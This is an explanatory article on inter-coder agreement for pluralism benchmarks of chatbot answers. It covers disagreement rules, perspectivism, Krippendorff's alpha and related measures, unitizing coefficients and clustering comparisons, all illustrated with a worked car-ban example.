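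Some evidence suggests that models apply codebooks better than they write them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes this as the clearest pattern in the literature and cites a 2025 study of medical education transcripts by Jennings and colleagues. When GPT-4o applied a human codebook, it reached a kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.71. When GPT-4 wrote its own categories, 31% matched human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. GPT-4 is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the 42%. The reasonable alternatives are a more lasting problem, because a test that uses the human list as the standard will count them as failures.

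Liu and colleagues dealt with that problem by asking an expert, a former teacher with a doctorate in education, to compare pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Their five models overlapped with the human coders by only 0.30 on average, against 0.52 between humans, but the expert preferred the human labels only slightly more often. Human labels won 51.5% of the 515 comparisons between a human and a model where the expert had a clear preference. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with humans, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3%.

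The results for single categories are more useful to someone building a codebook. The human coders agreed fairly well about when a teacher was asking for help planning an entire lesson, with an overlap of 0.50. In disputed cases, however, the expert endorsed that label 56% of the time when a model had applied it and 32% of the time when a human had. The humans seem to have shared an overly narrow reading of the category. For "tiered scaffolding" (giving pupils different levels of support), the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'. These percentages come from small numbers of cases and a single expert, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. Still, they show that coders can agree with each other and share the same mistake.

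*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) compared model labels with a human consensus on 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. Running the model several times and combining the results improved agreement only a little, but it helped identify labels that changed between runs, which people could then review. This check misses cases where a model is consistently wrong. These cases could be common, since the models in the study by Tamme and colleagues gave closely matching results across runs.

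### What to do when coders disagree

Suppose five coders check an answer about the car ban against the list of five reasons. All of them find Health and Access. Three find Trade, because the answer mentions traders' fears, and two do not, because it calls the fears exaggerated. Three also find Fairness. Nobody finds Street life. The coverage of this answer could be any of the following:

- 0.80, if a majority of coders is enough (four reasons out of five)
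- 0.67, if the researcher discards the two disputed reasons (two out of the remaining three)
- 0.64, if each reason counts by the share of coders who found it (3.2 out of five)
- 0.40, if all the coders have to agree (two out of five)

Majority voting takes little effort and doesn't require a meeting, but the same coders can lose every time. If the two coders who rejected Trade are shopkeepers, they may be the best judges of whether the answer presents shopkeepers' case, yet the other three can always outvote them.

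Coders can instead discuss the disputed cases until they reach a consensus. Discussion catches mistakes and exposes gaps in the codebook, but a senior or stubborn colleague may get their way for reasons unrelated to the text. The final agreement also does not show how well the codebook works when coders apply it independently, so a team should report how much its coders agreed before the discussion.

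Having an expert settle disagreements, called adjudication, is faster and more consistent than discussion. It replaces several people's readings with one person's, which is fine if the expert knows something the coders don't. An expert could plausibly know more than the coders about lesson planning, but is less likely to know more about whether an answer represents shopkeepers fairly, unless the expert is a shopkeeper.

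The remaining option is to keep every coder's labels. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) urges researchers to publish them, even if only for a small part of the data. Other people can then apply whichever rule they prefer. Anyone who wants a single score still has to choose a rule, but readers can see how much the choice matters. It matters a great deal in the example above, but readers couldn't tell that from a benchmark that included only the 0.80.

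### Is disagreement a form of error?

The traditional view is that disagreement between coders is a problem, because a measurement should depend on the thing measured and not on who took it. If a model's pluralism score rises because a different team did the coding, nobody can use the scores to compare models. Some disagreements are also simply mistakes, as when a coder misses a "not" or forgets a rule. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) supports allowing multiple readings, but still attributes some of the variation in labels to misinterpretation.

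Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, reject this view for much of qualitative research. The two psychologists developed a popular form of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns in texts. They accept that some of these methods use a fixed codebook, several coders and a measure of agreement. In their own version, reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher can work alone and without a codebook, and the researcher's background is a resource for interpretation. They call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand proof of reliable coding in reflexive thematic analysis.

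Braun and Clarke's argument depends on their view that researchers create themes by interpreting the data, so a second researcher who produces different themes hasn't overlooked anything. Many researchers instead write as though themes are already in the data, so that two competent people should find the same ones. Braun and Clarke add that categories which exist before the analysis are rarely more than topics. "Parking" is a topic in the debate about the car ban, raised both by people who want more parking and by people who want none. "Drivers treat the street as their property" is a theme in their sense, and it could connect seemingly unrelated letters about parking, noise and cycling.

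For pluralism scores, this argument seems strong when researchers are drafting the list of viewpoints but weak when they are matching answers to it. A perceptive reader may notice a viewpoint that two ordinary coders would not both notice, so requiring agreement at the drafting stage favours obvious topics. But once "drivers treat the street as their property" is on the list, other people should be able to check whether a chatbot's answer contains it. Braun and Clarke themselves suggest that a study meant to identify the good and bad aspects of a health service procedure might have done better with a codebook or a reliability approach.

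Researchers in language technology raise a different objection, which they call perspectivism. They keep the fixed categories and multiple coders but treat differences in their labels as a finding. Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. In one of her examples, someone is asked whether everything is OK and answers, "I'm just mad at my agent." Coders who must label this answer yes or no can reasonably choose either.

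The best evidence for perspectivism is that some disagreement persists even with many labels. If coders differed only through random errors, enough labels would reveal one dominant answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement remained as they collected more ratings. Coders' beliefs and identities also affect some judgments, such as what they find offensive. *Whose Values?* (2025) applies perspectivism to the values that people see in social media posts, on the grounds that no single label is correct for everyone.

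For this reason, some researchers now test programs on how well they predict the distribution of labels among coders, as in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. If 60% of coders find Trade in an answer and 40% do not, a program that predicts 80% and 20% has an error of 0.4, the sum of the two differences. A program that predicts the majority label with certainty has an error of 0.8, although a conventional test would mark it as correct.

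Even if all the labels are kept, a program may not learn from all of them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of program that predict how individual coders will label a text. The programs generally did better for coders who tended to agree with others. A judge model built this way could therefore be least accurate for the people whose readings a majority vote would have discarded.

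### Telling carelessness from a different reading

Both sides of this dispute need a way to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four coders read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The coders could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the coders who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

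In one pair, the first sentence was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One coder decided that the second followed from the first, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and all four coders rejected that explanation in the second round. Two coders answered "neither" because a low price doesn't determine the highest price, and everyone accepted that. The fourth called the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, though two of the others thought it made sense. Whether that label counts as an error or a legitimate reading therefore depends on whether its own coder or a majority of the others judges it.

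Of the 878 different labels that the sentence pairs received, the coders withdrew 129 (15%) as their own errors. Removing these raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other coders accepted raised it to 0.69, but part of that increase is automatic, because removing explanations that other coders reject also removes disagreements. After the coders withdrew their own errors, each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier coders had disagreed, so both the error rate and the remaining variation may be higher than in ordinary data.

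The coder's own later judgement is a fairer test than the majority's, because it doesn't penalize someone for being unusual. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to model this kind of error statistically, with a separate standard for each coder. The test isn't perfect, because a coder who reads three colleagues' explanations may be persuaded or give in, and the procedure records either as an earlier mistake. It can also miss a mistake if a stubborn coder defends a careless label.

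The pattern of disagreements can also help distinguish careless errors from different interpretations. Careless errors tend to be scattered, and a coder who sees the same text again a few weeks later will often correct them. A coder who interprets the text differently will make the same choice again and make similar choices about similar texts. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time, the models agreed with their own earlier labels more closely than the human coders agreed with each other. Random variation therefore explains little of the gap between models and people in that study. If many coders split over the same category, the codebook is the most likely cause.

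A researcher could ask the five coders to explain how they labeled the answer that calls traders' fears exaggerated. One might admit having read only half the sentence, and the researcher can correct that label. The others might stand by their labels, some counting the viewpoint because the answer mentions lost sales and some leaving it out because the answer dismisses them. The codebook then needs a rule on whether to count a viewpoint that an answer mentions only to reject. If the team can't agree on a rule, it should publish the scores with and without such viewpoints.

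## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure?

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely coders agree, compared with how closely they would agree by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspaper articles, speeches and similar material. For a pluralism score, it can show whether people who check the same answers against the same codebook find the same viewpoints in them.

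### The calculation

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how often two coders' labels for the same text differ. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels would differ if they were drawn at random, without replacement, from all the labels given to all the texts. An alpha of 0.8 means that coders disagree a fifth as often as they would by chance, not that 80% of their labels are right. Alpha falls below 0 if coders disagree more often than chance would predict.

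Suppose two coders, Ruth and Sam, check 100 chatbot answers about the car ban for the viewpoint that a ban would be unfair to low-paid shift workers. Both find it in the same 2 answers, and neither finds it in 90 others. Each also finds it in 4 answers where the other doesn't. They agree on 92%.

To calculate alpha, a researcher first counts the 200 labels. Twelve are "present" (two for each of the 2 answers that Ruth and Sam both marked "present" and one for each of the 8 disputed answers), and 188 are "absent". The researcher then enters each answer in a table twice, once with Ruth's label first and once with Sam's. An answer that both marked "present" adds 2 to the present–present cell, and a disputed answer adds 1 to each of the two mixed cells. Krippendorff calls this table a coincidence matrix.

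| | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Absent | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The mixed cells contain 16 of the 200 entries, so observed disagreement is 0.08. The probability that two labels drawn at random from the 200 differ is 2 × 12 × 188 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.113. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.113, or about 0.29.

Suppose Ruth and Sam check the same answers for a more common viewpoint, that a ban would clean the air. They agree that it is present in 46 answers and missing from 46. They again disagree on 8, with each finding it in 4 of them. Observed disagreement is still 0.08, but the bag now holds 100 slips of each kind, so expected disagreement is 2 × 100 × 100 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.503, and alpha is about 0.84. Ruth and Sam agree on 92% of the answers in both cases, but alpha is nearly three times as high for the more common viewpoint.

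### Why rare viewpoints get low alphas

When nearly every label is "absent", two random labels rarely differ, so expected disagreement is small. A few disputes are then enough to bring observed disagreement close to it.

Artstein and Poesio (2008) show in their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that for a rare label, measures like alpha come close to the share of one coder's "present" labels that the other coder also gave. Ruth found the fairness viewpoint in 6 answers, and Sam found it in only 2 of those, so their alpha is low. Their 92% agreement comes almost entirely from answers where neither found that viewpoint.

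Alpha can be low even when the coders are accurate, if the viewpoint is rare. Suppose each coder judges 95% of answers correctly, whether or not the viewpoint is present, and the coders make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of answers however common the viewpoint is, but alpha will be about 0.81 if half the answers contain it, 0.45 if 5% do and 0.25 if 2% do. The rarer the viewpoint, the more often the coders' "present" labels are wrong. At 5%, half of those labels are wrong, because the many answers without the viewpoint produce as many false positives as the few answers with it produce correct labels.

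This is a problem for pluralism tests, which are largely meant to find out whether models omit less common viewpoints. Suppose half of the 100 answers came from model A and half from model B. In the worst case, Ruth would find the fairness viewpoint in five of A's answers and one of B's, while Sam would find it in one of A's and five of B's. They would draw opposite conclusions about which model mentions fairness to shift workers more often. For clean air, the worst case would be 27 of A's answers and 23 of B's for Ruth, and the reverse for Sam, which hardly matters when testing whether a model ever mentions clean air.

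However, the models differ by four answers in both cases, so the effect on average unweighted coverage is the same. A low alpha for a rare viewpoint is therefore a serious problem for claims about that viewpoint, but a smaller one for the overall score.

### More coders, missing labels and degrees of disagreement

The method also works with more than two coders. If three coders label an answer "present", "present" and "absent", there are six ordered pairs of labels. The researcher counts each pair as 1/2, which is 1 divided by one less than the number of labels, so the answer adds 3 to the table in total, one for each label. If a coder skipped the answer, the researcher uses the remaining labels. An answer with only one label has no pairs, so the researcher excludes it. In Krippendorff's example, four coders label 12 texts but leave out 7 of the 48 possible labels. Of the 41 labels left,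 one is the only label for its text, so there are 40 to compare.

Some disagreements are also worse than others. Suppose coders grade an answer's treatment of the trade viewpoint as "absent", "mentioned" or "explained". A dispute between "absent" and "explained" is more serious than one between "mentioned" and "explained". To reflect this, the researcher multiplies each pair of labels by the square of the distance between them, in both the observed and the expected disagreement. Krippendorff gives several distances, including these:

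- Unordered labels, such as Health and Access: 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.
- Ordered labels, such as "absent", "mentioned" and "explained": the number of labels in the two ranks and any ranks between them, minus half the labels in the two end ranks. In his example, coders used the lowest three ranks 9, 13 and 10 times, so the distance from the lowest to the third is 32 − 9.5, or 22.5.
- Numbers with equal steps, such as points on a rating scale: the difference between them. A dispute between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.
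- Numbers with a true zero, such as how many sentences discuss trade: the difference divided by the sum. A dispute between one and two sentences then counts more than one between four and five.

For the same set of labels, these distances give alphas of 0.743, 0.815, 0.849 and 0.797. A researcher should choose the distance that suits the labels before calculating alpha, to avoid the temptation to report the highest result.

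### Percent agreement, pi and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two coders gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the number of categories and how common each one is. Coders who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Artstein and Poesio cite an example in which 95% of remarks belong to one category and 5% to another. Two coders who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the remarks.

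Several measures correct for this with the same formula:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement measures differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. A measure called S assumes that every label is equally likely. Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the label frequencies from all coders combined. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each coder's own frequencies. With two coders and unordered labels, alpha differs from pi only by a small correction for sample size.

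The table shows the results for Ruth and Sam. In the last column, the fairness viewpoint is as rare as before, but in all 8 disputed answers Ruth found it and Sam didn't, perhaps because she interprets it more broadly.

| Measure | Clean air | Fairness, disputes split evenly | Fairness, disputes all one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| S | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Scott's pi | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
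| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A weakness of S is that a researcher can raise it by adding a category nobody uses. A third, unused label would raise it from 0.84 to 0.88.

Kappa is higher in the last column because Ruth's and Sam's different habits reduce the agreement expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and shouldn't improve the result. Artstein and Poesio see some sense in kappa, since a share recommendation is more convincing when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than from two optimists. But they too recommend pi or alpha for testing whether other coders could reproduce the labels. The choice rarely matters much in practice. When they tested alpha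 with 18 coders, calculating chance agreement kappa's way made no difference before the third decimal place.

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to more than two coders and called the result kappa, so "kappa" in a paper may refer to either Fleiss's measure or Cohen's.

### Several viewpoints in one answer

An answer about the car ban can contain several viewpoints at once, so one option is to treat each viewpoint as a separate yes-or-no question with its own alpha. The separate alphas show which codebook entries coders disagree on most, which an average can hide. Artstein and Poesio describe a dialogue study in which coders decided, for each of several functions, whether a remark served it. Agreement, on a measure close to alpha, ranged from 0.76 on whether a remark answered something to 0.15 on whether it committed the speaker to a future action.

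The other option is to treat each coder's whole set of viewpoints as a single label and measure the distance between sets. The Jaccard distance is one minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of viewpoints in both sets divided by the number in either. If Ruth finds Health and Access in an answer and Sam finds Health and Trade, they share one viewpoint out of three, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If both find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, so the researcher has to add a rule that two empty sets match.

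If Ruth finds only Health and Sam finds Health, Access and Trade, the Jaccard distance is again 0.67. But here Sam finds everything Ruth does, whereas in the earlier case each found something the other didn't. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) proposes a distance that distinguishes these cases and tests it on content units from the Pyramid method for scoring summaries.

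In Artstein and Poesio's version of the formula, the MASI distance is the Jaccard distance multiplied by 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap in some other way and 1 if they share nothing. When Ruth finds only Health and Sam finds all three viewpoints, the distance is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22. When they share one viewpoint and each finds one the other missed, it is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. Some software, including the Python library NLTK, multiplies similarities instead and subtracts the result from one, which gives 0.78 and 0.89 for the same two cases. A paper that reports alpha "with MASI" should therefore state the formula.

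MASI may also be a poor choice for checking coverage scores. Suppose the reference set has five reasons. If Ruth finds only Health in an answer and Sam finds Health and two others, the answer's coverage is 0.20 by Ruth's coding and 0.60 by Sam's. If each finds two reasons and they share one, its coverage is 0.40 by both. Yet MASI gives the first pair of sets a smaller distance than the second. This is reasonable for testing whether the coders' readings are compatible, but not for testing whether they would give the answer the same score.

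The choice of distance can change alpha noticeably. In one of Artstein and Poesio's experiments, 18 people marked which expressions in a dialogue referred to the same thing. Alpha was 0.64 with the Jaccard distance and 0.69 with the Dice distance, which gives shared items more weight. In another experiment, where people also marked where a passage began and ended, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.998 depending on how their answers were compared. *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (2016) adds another version of alpha for texts with several labels.

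### How high is high enough?

Researchers usually cite two cut-offs from Krippendorff. They treat labels as reliable when alpha is 0.800 or above, and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. For example, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers found an average of about 0.69 between different models, which would barely reach the tentative range.

The formula does not imply either cut-off. Krippendorff chose the higher one, 0.800, because he had noticed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was lower. He offered 0.667 very cautiously, and Artstein and Poesio report that by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, on which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 guaranteed labels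 of reasonable quality, but they doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose. They also warn that the usual cut-offs do not apply to alphas based on distances between sets.

The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which programs could learn well from labels with a lot of random disagreement but had trouble with fairly consistent labels whose few disagreements followed a pattern. Similarly, in comparisons of models, random errors tend to even out over many answers, but a coder who keeps missing a viewpoint because one model words it unusually will lower that model's score every time.

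An alpha from a sample of texts is also only an estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff give the example of five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha for ordered labels was 0.76. They then recalculated alpha for 10,000 random samples of the available pairs of ratings, a procedure called bootstrapping. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. There was a 95% chance that the true alpha was below 0.80, but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. They consider using these probabilities more useful than testing whether coders agreed more than they would by chance, because agreement can be better than chance and the data still far too unreliable to use. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) proposes another way to calculate such intervals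 and provides free software that accepts user-defined distances.

Intervals matter most for rare viewpoints. Ruth and Sam both found the fairness viewpoint in two answers. If they had both marked one of those answers "absent", alpha would have been 0.16 instead of 0.29. If they had both found the viewpoint in one more answer, alpha would have been 0.39. The same change in the clean-air labels would leave alpha at 0.84.

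Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough to produce at least five chance agreements in each category. That takes 20 answers if each coder finds a viewpoint in half of them, but about 1,400 if each finds it in 6%. A researcher could use far fewer by choosing answers that seem likely to contain the viewpoint, but the resulting alpha would apply to that selection and not to the model's ordinary answers.

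### The dispute about chance

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that alpha and kappa dominate among dozens of agreement measures, but that complaints about them have grown since 2013. Critics cite results that look absurd. For example, if Ruth finds a viewpoint in one answer out of 100 and Sam finds it in none, they agree on 99% of the answers, yet alpha is exactly 0. If neither ever finds it, expected disagreement is zero, so alpha is undefined. Undefined values will be common in pluralism tests, because models often leave a viewpoint out altogether.

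Artstein and Poesio accept that this is surprising but consider it justified. Reliable coders must be able to tell categories apart. Sam could have written "absent" on all 100 answers without reading them, so the 99% figure is no evidence that he would recognize the viewpoint if he saw it.

Another objection is that real coders read the text, usually know what to write, and guess only when they are unsure, rather than drawing labels from a bag. On this view, alpha treats a lot of genuine agreement as luck. Hayes and Krippendorff reply, in effect, that the bag is meant to define a zero point, not to describe how coders behave. At that point labels have no statistical connection to the texts, which they argue makes the labels useless however the coders chose them. Krippendorff later blamed most of the supposed paradoxes on his critics' misleading language.

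The statistician Kilem Gwet based an alternative measure, AC1, on the objection about guessing. He assumes that coders guess only on difficult texts, and he estimates how much they guess from how evenly the labels are divided. If nearly all the labels are "absent", the estimate is low. With two labels, expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the overall share of "present" labels. For the fairness viewpoint, p is 0.06 and expected agreement is 0.11, so AC1 is 0.91. AC1 for clean air is 0.84, so the rare viewpoint now has the higher score. According to AgreeStat, Gwet's website, AC1 is also more stable, since for some patterns of labels the standard error of kappa-type measures stays above 0.3 no matter how many texts two coders label.

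AC1 also gives strange results. Suppose two coders ignore the answers and each mark a random 6% of them "present". They will agree about 89% of the time, and AC1 will be about 0.87, while alpha will be about 0. AC1 can be useful to someone who mainly wants to know how often two coders will give the same label, but alpha is better for judging whether coders can recognize a rare viewpoint. Artstein and Poesio recommend publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements, which for the fairness viewpoint is 2, 4, 4 and 90. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer and see how few of the agreements involve the viewpoint.

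### Agreement is not correctness

Alpha can be high even when all the coders make the same mistake, as Liu and colleagues' coders seem to have done by reading lesson planning too narrowly.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three properties of labels. Labels are stable if a coder would give the same ones again, replicable if other coders working independently from the same instructions would give them, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest of the three, but a trusted standard is rarely available, so most researchers test replicability. Discussion between coders can raise agreement without making the labels more replicable, and so can choosing coders who know each other well.

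Running one judge model twice tests little more than stability, even if neither run has access to the other's labels. Suppose 30 of 100 answers argue that a ban would hurt trade, 20 mention this argument only to dismiss it, and 50 leave it out. The codebook excludes dismissals, but the model counts them. Both runs label the same 50 answers "present", so alpha is 1, even though the viewpoint is present in only 30 of them. If a human coder who followed the codebook perfectly replaced one of the runs, alpha would fall to 0.59.

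Researchers can catch such errors by checking a sample of labels against a standard that does not come from the same model. Krippendorff also advises using enough coders to reflect the range of people who will have to understand the results. He warns that two may be too few. Ruth and Sam, for example, might agree on every answer because neither has run a shop.

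## How is agreement measured when coders draw their own boundaries?

Ordinary Krippendorff's alpha compares labels that coders chose from the same list for the same units. People who count viewpoints from scratch often share neither the list nor the units. One coder may mark a passage about shops as one unit while another marks it as two, and one may use the single label "Health" for material that the other divides between "Clean air" and "Safety". *Inter-annotator agreement in spoken language annotation* points out that most agreement studies avoid the problem by having coders label units defined in advance.

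Coders who draw their own boundaries can disagree about where a viewpoint begins and ends in the text, which passages express the same viewpoint, and how many viewpoints there are. Agreement on the number of viewpoints is the easiest to report, but it is weak evidence of agreement on the other two.

### Where a viewpoint begins and ends

Dividing a text into units is called unitizing. The simplest way to measure agreement on it is to treat every word as a unit and calculate ordinary alpha, but this counts a coder's single decision to label a 20-word passage as 20 decisions. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) therefore sets out versions of alpha for units of any length. The main one, u-alpha, has the same basic formula as ordinary alpha but uses lengths of text instead of numbers of labels.

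Suppose Ruth and Sam mark viewpoints in a 60-word answer about the car ban:

| | Health | Trade | No viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Words 1–20 | Words 21–50 | Words 51–60 |
| Sam | Words 1–30 | Words 31–50 | Words 51–60 |

They differ on words 21 to 30, so observed disagreement is 10/60, or 0.167. For expected disagreement, let L be the total length of text from both coders, here 120 words. With unordered labels, the formula is:

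expected disagreement = (L² − sum of the squared totals for each label) ÷ (L² − sum of the squared lengths of the units − total length of the gaps)

Health and Trade each total 50 words, and the gaps total 20. The four units have squared lengths of 400, 900, 900 and 400, which sum to 2,600. Expected disagreement is therefore (14,400 − 5,400) ÷ (14,400 − 2,600 − 20), or 0.764, and u-alpha is about 0.78. Subtracting the 2,600 in the denominator ensures that no unit is compared with itself.

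Two related coefficients help locate the disagreement. One measures only agreement on which text belongs to units and which to gaps, and it is 1 here because both coders marked the same 50 words. The other, cu-alpha, measures only agreement on the labels for text that both coders marked, and it is below 1 here.

U-alpha also counts agreement on gaps. If the answer continued for another 200 words that both coders left unmarked, u-alpha would rise to 0.88, although the coders would still disagree about the same ten words. Long background passages in a chatbot's answers can therefore make coders look more consistent at finding viewpoints than they are.

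### Comparing whole units instead of words

Ruth and Sam both found a health argument followed by a trade argument, so they arguably agree on the labels and differ only on where the boundary falls. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) proposed a measure that treats the case this way. Gamma first matches Ruth's units to Sam's, then measures how far the matched units differ.

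The cost of matching two units has a part for labels, usually 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different, and a part for position:

position cost = ((distance between starts + distance between ends) ÷ sum of the two lengths)²

Ruth's and Sam's health units start together, end 10 words apart and have a combined length of 50 words, so the penalty for matching them is (10/50)², or 0.04. The penalty for matching their trade units is also 0.04. A unit left without a partner adds a penalty of 1. A program searches for the set of matches with the lowest total penalty and divides that total by the average number of units per coder. Here the result is 0.08 ÷ 2, or 0.04. To find the result expected by chance, the program repeatedly cuts each coder's marked-up text at a random point, swaps the two parts and recalculates. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of the observed result to the average result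 from these random versions.

The two approaches differ most when one coder splits a unit. Suppose Ruth marks 20 words about trade as one claim, and Sam marks the same words as two claims of 10 words each. If they agree about everything else, U-alpha is 1, because both coders give every word the same label. For gamma, the best match pairs Ruth's unit with one of Sam's, with a penalty of (10/30)², or 0.11, and leaves Sam's other unit without a partner, with a penalty of 1. This disagreement matters in a study that counts claims. Krippendorff offers another coefficient, written with a capital U, that compares whole units and also detects splits.

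Gamma gives short units as much weight as long ones. In *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization*, Mathet gives the example of coders who agree on how to label "Barack Hussein Obama II" but not "Obama". They agree on half the units but four-fifths of the words. Gamma is the better fit for a pluralism score, where a ten-word viewpoint on shift workers may matter as much as a forty-word one on clean air. U-alpha suits a study of how much space an answer gives each viewpoint.

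Gamma also allows one coder's units to overlap. For example, "Poor families live on the busiest roads, so they would gain most from cleaner air" makes a health argument and a fairness argument in the same words. The free program for the unitizing alphas rejects data with such overlaps, according to its manual, *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016).

In simulations by Mathet and colleagues, gamma fell steadily as they added errors, while u-alpha sometimes rose or dropped below 0. This is weaker evidence for gamma than it seems, because they built the simulator for tasks where short units matter as much as long ones, and they tested a version of u-alpha that Krippendorff has since withdrawn. The revised version still ignores splits because it adds up lengths of matching text, which Krippendorff acknowledges loses the divisions within that text.

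Even coefficients from the same family can give different results for the same data. In Krippendorff's own example, two coders marked nine units between them, and his coefficients for unordered labels ranged from 0.34 to 0.49. A paper that reports "unitizing alpha" should therefore specify which coefficient it used.

### Which statements belong together

Once coders have agreed on the units, they can sort them into viewpoints. If they invent their own categories, the names are no use for comparison, so the measures below consider only which statements each coder put together. Take six statements about the car ban:

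1. The air would be cleaner.
2. Fewer children would get asthma.
3. There would be fewer crashes.
4. Disabled people would struggle to get in.
5. Families with small children would struggle to get in.
6. Night cleaners would have no way in.

Ruth sorts six items into Health {1,2,3}, Access {4,5} and Fairness {6}. Sam sorts the same items into Clean air {1,2}, Safety {3} and Access {4,5,6}. Both count three viewpoints.

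The Rand index is the share of pairs of statements that both coders treat the same way, either grouping them together or keeping them apart. Six statements make 15 pairs. Ruth and Sam both group 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and both keep nine other pairs apart, so they agree on 11 pairs. They disagree on the other four because only Ruth groups 3 with 1 and 2, and only Sam groups 6 with 4 and 5. The Rand index is 11/15, or 0.73.

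That figure flatters them, because coders who use many small groups will keep most pairs apart whatever they think of the statements. If two coders each sorted 100 statements at random into 20 groups of five, their Rand index would average 0.92. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie (1985) proposed in *Comparing partitions*, corrects for this:

adjusted Rand index = (T − E) ÷ (average of P and Q − E)

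P and Q are the numbers of pairs that each coder puts together, and T is the number that both put together. E is the value of T expected by chance, which is P × Q divided by the total number of pairs. Ruth and Sam each put four pairs together and share two, so E is 16/15, or about 1.07, and the index is (2 − 1.07) ÷ (4 − 1.07), or about 0.32. The index has the same scale as alpha.

*Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) shows that the adjusted index mainly reflects agreement on the largest groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size. A viewpoint with 50 comments has 1,225 pairs of comments, while one with 5 has 10. Two coders could therefore divide the rare viewpoints quite differently and still get a high score.

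B-cubed reduces this imbalance by giving every statement equal weight. It compares one coder's division with the other's, which is taken as the standard. For each statement, precision is the share of its group in the first division that the standard also groups with it. Recall is the share of its group in the standard that the first division also groups with it. Both counts include the statement itself. With Ruth's division as the standard, statement 6 has a precision of 1/3 because Sam grouped it with two statements that Ruth put elsewhere. Its recall is 1. Averaged over all six statements, precision and recall are both 0.78. If Sam's division were the standard, the two measures would swap values. B-cubed also has a version for statements that belong to several groups, such as one that gives two reasons.

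However, B-cubed has no correction for chance. A coder who put every statement in a group of its own would have perfect precision.

### A finer division or a conflicting one?

Two coders can divide statements differently because one draws finer distinctions or because they disagree about which statements belong together. Variation of information helps to tell these cases apart. As Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) explain in *V-Measure*, it is the sum of two conditional entropies. Each measures how much uncertainty remains about a statement's group in one division when its group in the other is known.

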